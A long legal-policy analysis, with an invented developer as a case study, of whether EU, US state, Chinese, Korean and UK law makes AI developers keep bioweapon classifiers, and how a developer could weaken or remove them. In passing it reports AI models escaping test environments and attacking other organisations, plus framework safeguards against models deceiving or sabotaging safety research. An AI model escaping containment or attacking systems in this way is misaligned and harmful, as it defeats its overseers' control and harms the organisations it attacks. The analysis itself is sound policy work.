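The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluations can take place before a model's release. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (AP, 2026) reports that the Commission can also interview a company's staff and cut off its access to the EU market, and that it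 was hiring 38 more people for the AI Office.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Fines that large could change a company's decision about its classifiers, though New York's probably could not. The invented company from the earlier example spends $10 billion a year on running its models. If its annual revenue were $20 billion, the largest possible fine would be $600 million. Removing a classifier that cost 1% of its spending would save $100 million a year, so the fine could wipe out six years of savings. Removing one that cost 5% would save $500 million a year, and the fine could wipe out slightly more than one year of savings. However, the company would discount the fine by the chance of never being caught.

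### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. One group of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other concerned safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Mätzler, whose law firm represents AI providers in Europe, adds that companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

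Those questions could easily cover bioweapon classifiers. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the AI Office had asked the largest companies what they had in place, how they used outside experts to test their models, and how they monitored the models once they were on the market. A truthful answer from Anthropic would have to mention its classifiers. If an answer is inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq. Its testers could then try to get past any biological safeguards the company described.

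Since then, the Commission has focused mostly on hacking. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies do report incidents, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. She said a formal investigation was possible. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or an order over a biological safeguard.

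*Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, an October report by the Swiss news agency AWP, quotes Virkkunen as saying that the risks are currently concentrated in cybersecurity and that biological weapons are among the more serious dangers in the future. The AI Office may therefore take some time to decide whether a developer can do without a classifier. Virkkunen also said that a company should not put a system on the market if it believes the system is very dangerous. Anthropic has said that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, so the model would come close to that description if one ignored its safeguards. Her remark therefore makes sense only if regulators judge the model and its safeguards together.

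The hacking cases also raise the question of whether the Act covers models before release, which could matter for classifiers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that lawyers contest the Act's reach. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Commission's guidelines start the lifecycle at the beginning of training, and Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development as well as its use. The same question would apply to any unreleased models tested on Anthropic's contractor platforms. If the Act is read to exclude unreleased models, a European duty to reduce biological risk might begin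 only at release.

The Commission also depends heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which three campaign groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argued that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to check them. Without that capacity, the Commission could easily miss a weakened classifier.

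### The ban on AI-generated intimate imagery

On 2 December 2026, a much more specific European rule took effect, banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The rule does not cover biology, but it is the closest EU law comes to requiring AI companies to build in protection against a particular kind of misuse.

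The amended Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, prohibits a company from putting a system on the market if the system's purpose is to make such material. The prohibition also applies if the system's design or capabilities make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to reliably prevent it.

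Lawmakers have written a prohibition that works, for an ordinary image generator, as a duty to have safeguards. Suppose a company sells a general-purpose generator that can produce realistic pictures of people, and some customers will foreseeably ask it for illegal images. To sell the system in the EU, the company must either make it incapable of producing those images or install safeguards that reliably stop it from doing so. Published policies alone are not enough. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* reports that negotiators added the exception for systems with effective safety measures to spare general-purpose models.

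The company still chooses the technology. UA.News' *EU bans non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports that providers must introduce content filtering and block prohibited requests, but the Act does not name those techniques. Many companies will probably use filters anyway, because an image classifier can check a picture before the user sees it. Of the five legal positions, the ban is a duty to reduce risk by chosen means, but it is far more demanding than Article 55 because it names the output that the company must prevent. The penalties are also higher, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

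The ban also seems to require companies to keep their safeguards. *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, a private guide to the Act, says the ban covers systems already on the market on 2 December. If that is right, a company that switched off its filters after launch would presumably face the same legal risk as one that never had any. The Commission's draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, may settle the question.

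### Could the EU do the same for biological weapons?

The EU could similarly prohibit the sale of any model for which detailed help with a biological weapon is a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the model has adequate measures to reliably prevent it. The imagery ban shows that European lawmakers are willing to hold a company responsible for misuse it never intended, and to require safeguards before a product can be sold.

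EU lawmakers can also act quickly. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, notes that the Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban and that the Council, which represents the member states, introduced it in March 2026. It took effect less than nine months later. A scandal over sexualised images made with xAI's Grok had created the political pressure. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, criticises lawmakers for rushing the ban and bypassing the Act's own procedure for adding prohibitions. Biological weapons have so far produced no comparable scandal, so there is less pressure to legislate on them.

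The comparison is weaker for the content itself. An intimate picture of a real person who has not consented is harmful as soon as it exists, and very few people have a legitimate reason to make one. But biological information often has legitimate uses, so a biological version of the ban would need to define dangerous help, and would probably need an exception for vetted scientists.

The word "reliably" would also cause problems. Even Anthropic's best-performing classifier system had a serious vulnerability. A court might still accept such a system as reliable prevention, since the law asks only for "reasonable and adequate" measures. But a jailbreak that anyone can copy makes the forbidden answer reproducible, and a developer would want to know how long it had to fix such a jailbreak before breaking the law. The same problem exists with images, but it is more serious for biology because a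 single successful project could kill many people and regulators cannot tell at a glance whether an answer would have worked.

### China's filtering rules

China has gone further than the EU in telling companies to filter. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They forbid providers to generate several kinds of content, including obscenity and content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism or subversion. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report it to the authorities.

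China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the details in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document it issued in February 2024. Providers use it to assess their services before registering them. It calls for them to check the safety of user input in every conversation. They must also keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. A second bank contains questions the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025. It is formally only recommended, but companies that want to register their services have a strong reason to follow it.

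The second percentage limits wrongful refusals, which a rule about robustness alone would not do. But the 5% limit is loose. A service could meet it while refusing a hundred times the share of harmless questions that Anthropic's system refused in December 2025, though the two figures are only roughly comparable because the test questions are not a sample of ordinary traffic.

It is less clear whether these requirements cover biological weapons. The 2024 document tells providers to pay attention to the risk that people will use generative AI to make biological or chemical weapons, but only in a general passage about long-term dangers. The list of risks that the refusal questions must cover concentrates on political content, discrimination and similar matters, and does not mention biological or chemical weapons. An official could treat instructions for a pathogen as a threat to national security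 or as support for terrorism, and a cautious company might block them for that reason. But a company could probably pass the test without asking its model any questions about virology.

China's rules are also an awkward model for other countries because their main purpose is to control political speech, and requiring filters to inspect every message serves that purpose very well. A democratic legislature that wanted to require a bioweapon classifier would have to limit the requirement to a narrow, clearly defined danger.

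### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires operators of AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computation to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, and to have a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The government set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same figure as in the American state laws. As in the EU, the duty continues after release and the company chooses its safeguards.

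The Korean duty is much weaker in practice than the European one, and would do far less to deter a developer from cutting spending on its classifiers. Nothing that accompanies the Act is as detailed on biological risk as the European code. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is trivial for a company that trains models of this size. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

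The United Kingdom has no statute that requires frontier developers to assess or reduce biological risk. Its AI Security Institute tests models and safeguards, including Anthropic's classifiers, but only by agreement with the companies, and it cannot order them to install anything. The government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and covers attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting their training data, not the use of a working system to cause harm. The Online Safety Act, as Parliament passed it in 2023, requires social media and search services to tackle illegal material, including terrorist content. Parliament designed it mainly for content that users share or search for, so it does not fit private chatbot conversations well.

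British users may still benefit from foreign rules, since a developer that builds a classifier to satisfy the Commission has little reason to switch it off for them. But British law would not stop the developer from doing so.

### How the jurisdictions compare

The table shows which legal position is closest to each jurisdiction's rules on bioweapon classifiers as of December 2026. The EU's imagery ban has its own row because it is stricter than the rules on biology.

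| Jurisdiction | Closest legal position | Consequence for a developer with no bioweapon classifier |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | No duty | Lawful, though officials have used export controls against a model after a jailbreak |
| California (New York and Illinois from January 2027) | Disclose safeguards and follow one's own policy | Large developers risk a fine if their framework promises a classifier |
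| European Union, models with systemic risk | Reduce risk by chosen means | Lawful only if other measures keep the risk acceptable for as long as the model is in use |
| European Union, intimate imagery and child abuse material | Reduce risk by chosen means, with the forbidden output named in law | None, because the ban does not cover biology |
| China | Run a named safeguard, for prohibited content in general | Input checks are expected, but the required tests do not clearly cover biological weapons |
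| South Korea | Reduce risk by chosen means | Lawful if other measures reduce the risk, with very small fines if they do not |
| United Kingdom | No duty | Lawful |

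## What follows in law if a developer removes or weakens a classifier?

In the United States, a large developer that never promised a bioweapon classifier in its published framework can generally switch one off without telling anyone. A developer that did promise one can usually avoid a penalty by amending the framework first. EU law is stricter because the developer must keep the biological risk acceptable regardless of its framework. Consumer protection law prohibits false claims about safeguards but seldom requires the safeguards themselves. A developer that carelessly removed a classifier could owe large damages for negligence, but only if an attack followed and the victims could prove that the removal caused it.

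Calder is an invented company with annual revenue well above $500 million. It sells access to a frontier model that can give a novice real help with a pathogen, and it screens the model's answers with a classifier. On 1 March 2027, when the California and New York laws will both be in force, Calder switches the classifier off to save $100 million a year in serving costs. It does not change the model's parameters, so the model still refuses most dangerous requests.

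### California's 30-day rule

If Calder's framework names the classifier, the company breaks California's SB 53 on 1 March, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. It could avoid this by amending the framework first. SB 53 does not require anyone to approve an amendment and does not prohibit one that lowers protection. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer that makes a material modification must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. As DLA Piper notes, the law does not define a material modification, but Calder could hardly claim that deleting the only safeguard it had named against biological weapons was immaterial. The justification doesn't have to be a good one. Reducing serving costs would arguably be enough, though few companies would want to publish that reason.

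The 30-day period means Calder's website could describe a classifier for a month after it was switched off. Calder could approve the amendment internally on 1 March, switch off the classifier later that day and publish the new text on 31 March. Calder would argue that it was following its current framework. The Attorney General could reply that the law requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, and that the old text had become a misleading statement about compliance. Calder might answer that the statement was true when it was made months earlier. The statute doesn't clearly settle either point, so a cautious company would publish the new text before switching off the classifier.

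If the framework promises only "appropriate mitigations", Calder does not have to amend it or announce the change. The Attorney General would have to prove that refusal training alone was inappropriate, and would probably have a stronger case if Calder had broken a promise about procedure. SB 53 requires a framework to cover how the developer reviews its mitigations when deciding to deploy a model, but it does not mention a later decision to remove one. Some companies fill this gap themselves. OpenAI, for example, promises a new assessment after such changes. If Calder had made a similar promise and skipped the assessment, the Attorney General could prove the breach from the company's records, without needing a biologist to testify.

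### Is it still the same model?

A developer must also publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Calder would say that it had not modified the model. The law's wording supports that argument fairly well, because the examples of material modifications in the rule for counting training compute are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which both change a model's parameters. But customers use the model and the classifier as one product, and removing the classifier could affect public safety more than another round of fine-tuning would.

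SB 53 also leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so Calder could write a test that ignores classifiers.

### What California's Attorney General could do

If a court counted the broken promise and the misleading website as separate violations, at up to $1 million each, Calder might owe $2 million, or 2% of what it saves in a year. SB 53 has no provision for ordering a company to turn a classifier back on, but it preserves remedies under other laws. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice, so a court might order Calder to run the classifier for as long as its framework promises one. Calder could then amend the framework and ask the court to lift the order.

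Before acting, the Attorney General would have to find out that the developer had removed or weakened the classifier. Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework. Large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but these cover only the risk from using their models internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but switching off a safeguard does not count as one.

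California forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a violation to the Attorney General, if those employees are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. An engineer who maintained the classifier might well qualify for this protection, but a salesperson who heard about its removal would not.

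### New York and Illinois

New York has the same 30-day rule and the same unclear phrase about substantial modification. A vague framework is slightly riskier for a developer there, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it applies mitigations, while California requires only a description of its approach. New York's Attorney General could argue that "appropriate mitigations" is not a detailed description and seek a penalty for the framework itself.

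A court would probably hesitate to count each day without the classifier as a new violation, because the legislature wrote a daily penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement but none for violating a framework. If a court did count each day, at up to $3 million per violation after the first, Calder could owe almost $1.1 billion for a year.

The original act would have given the state more grounds for a case against Calder. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the act prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required an independent audit every year. The 2026 amendment removed both provisions, along with a section protecting employees who reported safety concerns. Under the old ban, Calder could have argued that the ban didn't apply because it deployed the model while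 the classifier was still running. The state could have replied that deployment continues for as long as the company offers the model to customers.

Illinois could not accuse Calder of breaking its own framework in March 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect in January 2027, but the audits and the duty to write and follow a framework start a year later. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies as soon as the Act takes effect, so Calder could not legally keep telling Illinois customers that the classifier was running.

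If Calder had broken its framework in March 2028 instead, an independent auditor would have had to report any material deviation, explain it and recommend improvements. The auditor could not have had a financial interest in Calder, and its fee could not have depended on the findings. Calder would have had to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send a copy to the Attorney General. If the report had arrived in December, the public might not have learned of the breach until January 2029, ten months after it happened.

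### The European Union

The wording of Calder's framework matters much less in Europe. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the company to keep mitigating biological risk while the model is on the market, so removing the classifier is unlawful if the remaining safeguards leave too much risk. Calder couldn't avoid this duty by calling the altered product a new model, because the Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes in its sample framework, treat a provider's further development of a model as part of the same lifecycle.

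Most of the sample follows the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), so it gives a good idea of what a signatory would have to do before 1 March. The Code calls for a full risk assessment whenever a company makes, or is about to make, a material change to a model's capabilities or configuration, and whenever there is a change in the assumptions behind its decision that the risk was acceptable. Calder had assumed a working classifier when it made that decision, so it would need a new assessment even though the model's parameters were the same. Under the Code, signatories also recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their mitigations are effective.

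A signatory records its assessment in a Model Report, which it gives to the AI Office. If a deliberate change to a model requires an updated report, the company should finish the update before it puts the change on the market, under the Code. It must then give the AI Office access to the update within five business days of confirming it. Signatories must also keep their technical documentation current and preserve it for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. These records could later help an investigator work out what Calder had changed.

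Calder would not need the Commission's permission. It could send the AI Office an update arguing that refusal training was enough. But that claim would be in writing, the AI Office can test the model, and Calder would have to explain why Anthropic's evidence for adding classifiers did not apply. If Calder had not signed the Code, it would have no Model Report to update but would still have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The AI Office can also demand corrections, so it could in effect make Calder restore the classifier or find something as good.

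| Jurisdiction | Framework names the classifier | Framework promises "appropriate mitigations" | Who learns of the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Breach unless Calder amends the framework first | Lawful unless the state proves that the other mitigations are inappropriate | The public, within 30 days of a material amendment; otherwise perhaps nobody |
| New York | As in California, with a higher maximum for repeat violations | As in California, but the framework itself may be too vague | As in California |
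| Illinois, from 2028 | As in New York | As in California | As in California, and an auditor once a year |
| European Union | Unlawful if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Unlawful if the remaining risk is unacceptable | The AI Office, through an updated Model Report, if Calder signed the Code |

### Weakening a classifier without removing it

A company that wants to save money or please customers has less obvious options than switching its classifier off.

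Calder could raise the score at which the classifier blocks an answer. Suppose the classifier caught 950 of 1,000 malicious requests before the change and catches 700 after it. The number that get through rises from 50 to 300, while wrongful blocks fall from 50,000 to 20,000, which biologists would welcome. Calder could still truthfully say that it runs a bioweapon classifier. It would break its framework only if it had promised a level of performance there, as Anthropic has in its policy. To prove the breach, the state would need test results from before and after the change, and Calder might be the only one to have them. American developers may also redact details from a published framework to protect trade secrets or public safety. California, Illinois and New York make them keep the unredacted version for five years, so the state could at least seek it in a lawsuit.

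In Europe, changing a classifier's threshold is a change of configuration, and the dispute would be about whether the change was material. A sixfold increase in missed attacks probably would be material. But developers adjust thresholds often and could hardly do a full assessment each time.

Calder could also keep the old model's classifier and release its next model without one. Outsiders would notice this more easily, because all three states require a transparency report for each new frontier model. In that report, a large developer must summarise its risk assessments and the steps it took to follow its framework, but it need not list the safeguards the model lacks. If the framework promised a classifier for "our most capable models", the parties would argue about whether the new model was one of them.

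A small enough model could fall outside the American laws altogether. Developers often use distillation, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. New York's original act covered models distilled from a frontier model, but according to Cooley the amended version does not. A distilled model that took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train might therefore need no classifier and no report, even if it had learned much of the stronger model's biology. Staying under the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would be harder.

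Widening an exemption would be the hardest change to challenge in the United States. Suppose Calder lets 200 vetted laboratories use the model without the classifier and later extends the exemption to 20,000 customers. The model has not changed, and the classifier still runs for everyone else. The company would break its framework only if the framework specified who could qualify. European rules fit this case better because a material change in the conditions in which a model operates calls for a new assessment. METR counts the number of users and the model's exposure to malicious actors among these conditions, or "affordances".

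### Accusations against OpenAI

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the group, the Midas Project, had objected to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires models with that rating to have safeguards to stop them deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

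OpenAI denied breaking the law. In *GPT-5.3-Codex*, its safety report for the model, the company said it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. It also conceded that the wording of its framework was ambiguous.

OpenAI's denial had two weak points. First, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Second, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. In February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

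The dispute suggests how Calder might drop its classifier without amending its framework. It could announce that the framework, properly understood, required a classifier only for models above some further threshold, and that this model was below it. SB 53 requires notice and a justification for a material modification, but it has no test for when a clarification becomes one. If courts accept the developer's reading whenever the text is ambiguous, an ambiguous framework will protect a developer better than a clear one.

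A more serious accusation followed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, who both thought that a model OpenAI was using internally had met the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Calvin said that at that level the framework requires OpenAI to put safeguards in place before it continues development. SB 53 applies even when a model is used internally, because it requires frameworks to cover internal use.

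The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* says that companies consistently set their commitments aside when these get in the way of a release. The group campaigns on this subject, and its claims are allegations, not findings by a court. But they show how much enforcement of these laws may depend on outsiders who compare a company's promises with its published reports. Outsiders can check a rating in a safety report this way much more easily than a classifier's threshold.

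### False claims about safeguards

Calder could also break consumer protection law by what it tells customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which include claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. If Calder still advertised its classifier in April, the FTC could bring a case before anyone was hurt. It could also bring one against a small developer, which the penalties in the state AI laws do not reach.

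Calder could avoid the problem by deleting the claim. It might also argue that the claim made no difference to customers, since most never ask about pathogens and some would welcome the classifier's removal. The FTC's best evidence would be that a hospital or government department had chosen Calder for its safety record.

The FTC can also act against unfair practices, meaning those that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. It has used this power against companies whose poor data security let criminals in, and in 2015 a federal appeals court upheld its authority to do so in a case against the Wyndham hotel group. Removing a bioweapon classifier is fairly similar to poor data security, because in both cases a criminal does the harm and the company is at fault for making it easier. But if removing the classifier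 raised the yearly chance of an attack by one in a thousand, a court might not call the injury "likely", however many people an attack would kill.

The FTC would also have to make its order specific. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to make its data security reasonable, because the order was not specific enough about what the company had to do. An order to run a classifier would probably survive that objection better than an order to use appropriate safeguards.

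The FTC opened an investigation into leading AI developers in 2026, which may show how far it thinks these powers extend. The investigation does not mean that any company has broken the law.

### Was the removal careless?

If someone used Calder's model in an attack, the victims could sue Calder for negligence. They would have to show that Calder owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused their injuries.

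American courts sometimes judge negligence by a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is negligent if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Calder's classifier costs $100 million a year. The earlier invented figures assumed that removing it raises the yearly chance of a $5 trillion attack by one in a thousand, which makes *PL* $5 billion, or 50 times the burden. If the true increase were one in 100,000, *PL* would be $50 million, half the burden, and the removal would look reasonable. Nobody knows the true probability, so a jury would have to choose between estimates.

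Calder might argue that it never owed the public a classifier and could withdraw one it had offered voluntarily. People who volunteer to protect others can take on a duty of care, but courts generally ask whether they left anyone worse off than if they had done nothing, or whether anyone relied on them. Switching off the classifier puts the public back where it would have been without one, and the victims may never have heard of Calder, let alone relied on its classifier. The victims' better argument is that Calder sells the model that creates the danger, so it is not a bystander.

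Calder's own framework could help the victims sue for negligence. The New York and Illinois laws create no private right to sue, but all three state laws leave other legal duties in place. California courts can presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute meant to prevent that kind of harm, and victims might argue that breaking a framework counts as breaking the statute. This risk gives developers' lawyers another reason to keep frameworks vague.

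### The suits over self-harm safeguards

The closest litigated example concerns suicide. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died that April after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in a California state court. They later amended their complaint to allege that the company had relaxed its safeguards before his death. According to the family, OpenAI first told its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, then told them to stay in such conversations, and later removed the subject from its list of prohibited content. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, several over suicides.

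OpenAI denied that it had caused Raine's death. It said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had got around its protections. By the end of 2025, no court had decided whether the company was liable.

The family also claims that ChatGPT was a defective product. This kind of claim could suit a case over a removed classifier, because the plaintiff can challenge the product's design without proving what the executives knew. Courts have not resolved whether a chatbot counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot go ahead, but the parties later agreed to settle.

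European law is clearer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It holds manufacturers liable for defects caused by updates under their control, and does not reduce that liability just because someone else contributed to the harm. If Calder's model went on sale after that date, victims in Europe could argue that switching off the classifier made it defective.

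### Proving that the removal caused an attack

Causation is disputed even in the Raine case, where the user was the victim and the conversations survive. A biological attack would be much harder to trace to a developer. The victims would be strangers to the company, the harm would come through a criminal's actions, and investigators might never learn which models the attacker had used. New York's law expressly leaves a large developer free to argue that another person was responsible.

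Even if investigators find the attacker's conversations with Calder's model, the victims must still show that the attack would probably not have happened if the classifier had been running. The jury might accept a 95% chance that the classifier would have blocked the answers. It would then have to decide whether the attacker would have failed without them, since he might have found the same help in a journal or from another company's model. If the jury puts the chance that he would have failed at 52%, the combined probability is 0.95 × 0.52, or about 49%. The claim fails, even though each step was more likely than not.

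Better evidence could raise these figures. A record of weeks of detailed troubleshooting would be much more persuasive than a few leaked facts. In many American courts, the removal need not be the only cause of the harm, so the attacker's guilt would not automatically excuse Calder if it should have foreseen the misuse. Calder would have difficulty arguing that it never considered misuse, because it had installed a bioweapon classifier.

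Even a successful suit would not help the people killed, and it would leave most survivors largely uncompensated. If Calder were worth $300 billion and an attack did $5 trillion of damage, the company could cover only 6% of it. Its executives might discount even a $300 billion loss, because an attack in any given year is unlikely and the victims might fail to prove their case.

People who learned of the removal in March 2027 could try to sue before any attack, but federal courts hear only plaintiffs who face a concrete and imminent injury. A small chance of a future epidemic, shared with everyone else in the country, would probably not qualify.

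## How could a law require safeguards and their upkeep?

A legislature could require a bioweapon classifier by naming it in a statute, or by setting a test that an unprotected model would fail. It could also give officials a say over a developer's safety plan, its releases or its government contracts. Most of these designs work better at release than afterwards. To stop a developer from weakening a classifier later, a law needs a baseline and someone outside the company who can compare new versions with it.

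No bill before Congress in December 2026 would require developers to run a classifier. The FRONTIER Act comes closest. It would let a federal official set minimum rules for safety frameworks. In an emergency, it would also let the Secretary of Commerce forbid a company from offering a model without particular safeguards. The bill expires on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Naming the technology

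The simplest statute would forbid large developers from offering a frontier model to the public unless a classifier screens every exchange for help with biological weapons. It would require developers both to deploy the classifier and to keep it running, because they would break the law on any day they offered the model without it. An inspector could check compliance from the company's systems without first judging how dangerous the model was.

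A developer could comply with a useless classifier, though, by setting the threshold so high that it blocked almost nothing. If somebody invented a better safeguard, developers would also have to keep paying for the old one until the legislature amended the statute.

The US Clean Air Act, which makes it illegal to remove or disable a car's emission controls, is a precedent for banning the removal of classifiers. That ban works because other provisions set emission limits for new cars, so manufacturers fit the controls in the first place. A ban on removing classifiers would also need a companion rule that leads developers to deploy them.

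### Setting a performance standard

A law could instead specify a result and let developers choose how to achieve it. For example, it might allow no more than one serious vulnerability per 100,000 attempts by skilled testers. It would also have to cap wrongful refusals.

Testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a single success to be 95% confident that a system met the standard of one in 100,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, the chance of finding nothing in *n* attempts would be about e<sup>−*n*/100,000</sup>, which falls to 5% at roughly 300,000 attempts. At the pace of Cunningham and colleagues' testers, that many attempts would take about 2,600 hours. The best system in their study had one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. That is about half the permitted rate, but with so little data the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.4 per 100,000, so the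 system would not have passed.

Developers can also cheat on tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and switch on their full pollution controls only then, as US regulators announced in 2015. A developer could apply a stricter classifier threshold to accounts it recognised as the regulator's. Testers could make this harder by using ordinary customer accounts and repeating the tests without warning. Repeated testing would also create a continuing duty to keep the classifier up to standard. But attackers improve, so a classifier that passed in March might fail in September even if the developer hadn't changed it. The law would have to specify how long the developer had to fix it.

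### Approving the developer's plan

A regulator could require each developer to submit a plan for reducing biological risk. If the approved plan included a classifier, the developer would have to run it and would need the regulator's permission to remove it. The state laws don't require such permission. Developers could also fit their plans to their products, so a company with only a few vetted customers could propose other safeguards.

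This design depends on the reviewers, who see mostly what the company shows them and may approve a document without testing anything. Before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, federal regulators approved a BP spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico that listed walruses among the animals to protect, although no walruses live there.

### Approval before release

Under a licensing system like the one for new medicines, a developer could not release a model until a government agency agreed that it was safe enough. The agency could test the classifier and withhold approval if it was too weak.

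Senator Mitt Romney and several colleagues proposed something similar in December 2024. Their Preserving American Dominance in AI Act would have created an office in the Department of Commerce to review the most capable models before deployment and check their safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber misuse. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Requiring approval before release creates a strong duty to deploy safeguards, but developers must keep them only if the licence has conditions that continue after release. Approval is also slow for an industry that releases new models every few months.

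### Emergency orders

A government could leave developers alone until it found a serious danger, then order the developer responsible to restrict or withdraw its model. The order could let the company resume service once it had installed a working classifier. This approach puts almost no burden on careful companies. But officials have to learn of the danger first, and they would be unlikely to notice if a company quietly changed its classifier's threshold. The power is also easy to misuse, as the export-control directive against Anthropic in June suggests.

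### Notice or approval before weakening a safeguard

The most direct way to make a developer keep its classifier would be to require it to notify a regulator, or get the regulator's permission, before weakening the classifier. The developer would test the old and new versions on the same dangerous and harmless questions and submit both sets of results.

Requiring permission for every change would be unworkable, because developers adjust classifiers often and urgent fixes cannot wait. In the United States, the operator of a nuclear power plant may alter it without permission unless the change would, for example, make an accident more than minimally more likely. A law on classifiers could likewise let developers make changes without permission when the new version performed at least as well as the old one.

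The rule would need a margin for error. Suppose the old version caught 950 of 1,000 dangerous requests and the new one catches 940. With samples of that size, a difference of one percentage point could easily be chance. But if the law allowed a drop of two points with each update, a developer could let the detection rate fall from 95% to 75% over ten updates without asking permission, and the classifier would miss five times as many dangerous requests as before. The regulator should therefore compare each version with the best earlier one, not just the last.

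Developers could still evade the rule by exempting more customers from an unchanged classifier, so the law would also have to treat wider exemptions as weakening the safeguard.

### Conditions on public contracts

Governments could refuse to buy from any developer that does not run a bioweapon classifier. This would require no new regulator, and a company that falsely certified its compliance to get federal money could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. The federal policy on synthetic DNA already uses public funding this way.

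A safeguard condition in government contracts would bind only companies that wanted the business, and only for as long as the contract lasted. A developer could also use classifiers on the version that civil servants used and leave the public version unprotected, unless the condition covered its other products.

### The FRONTIER Act's minimum rules

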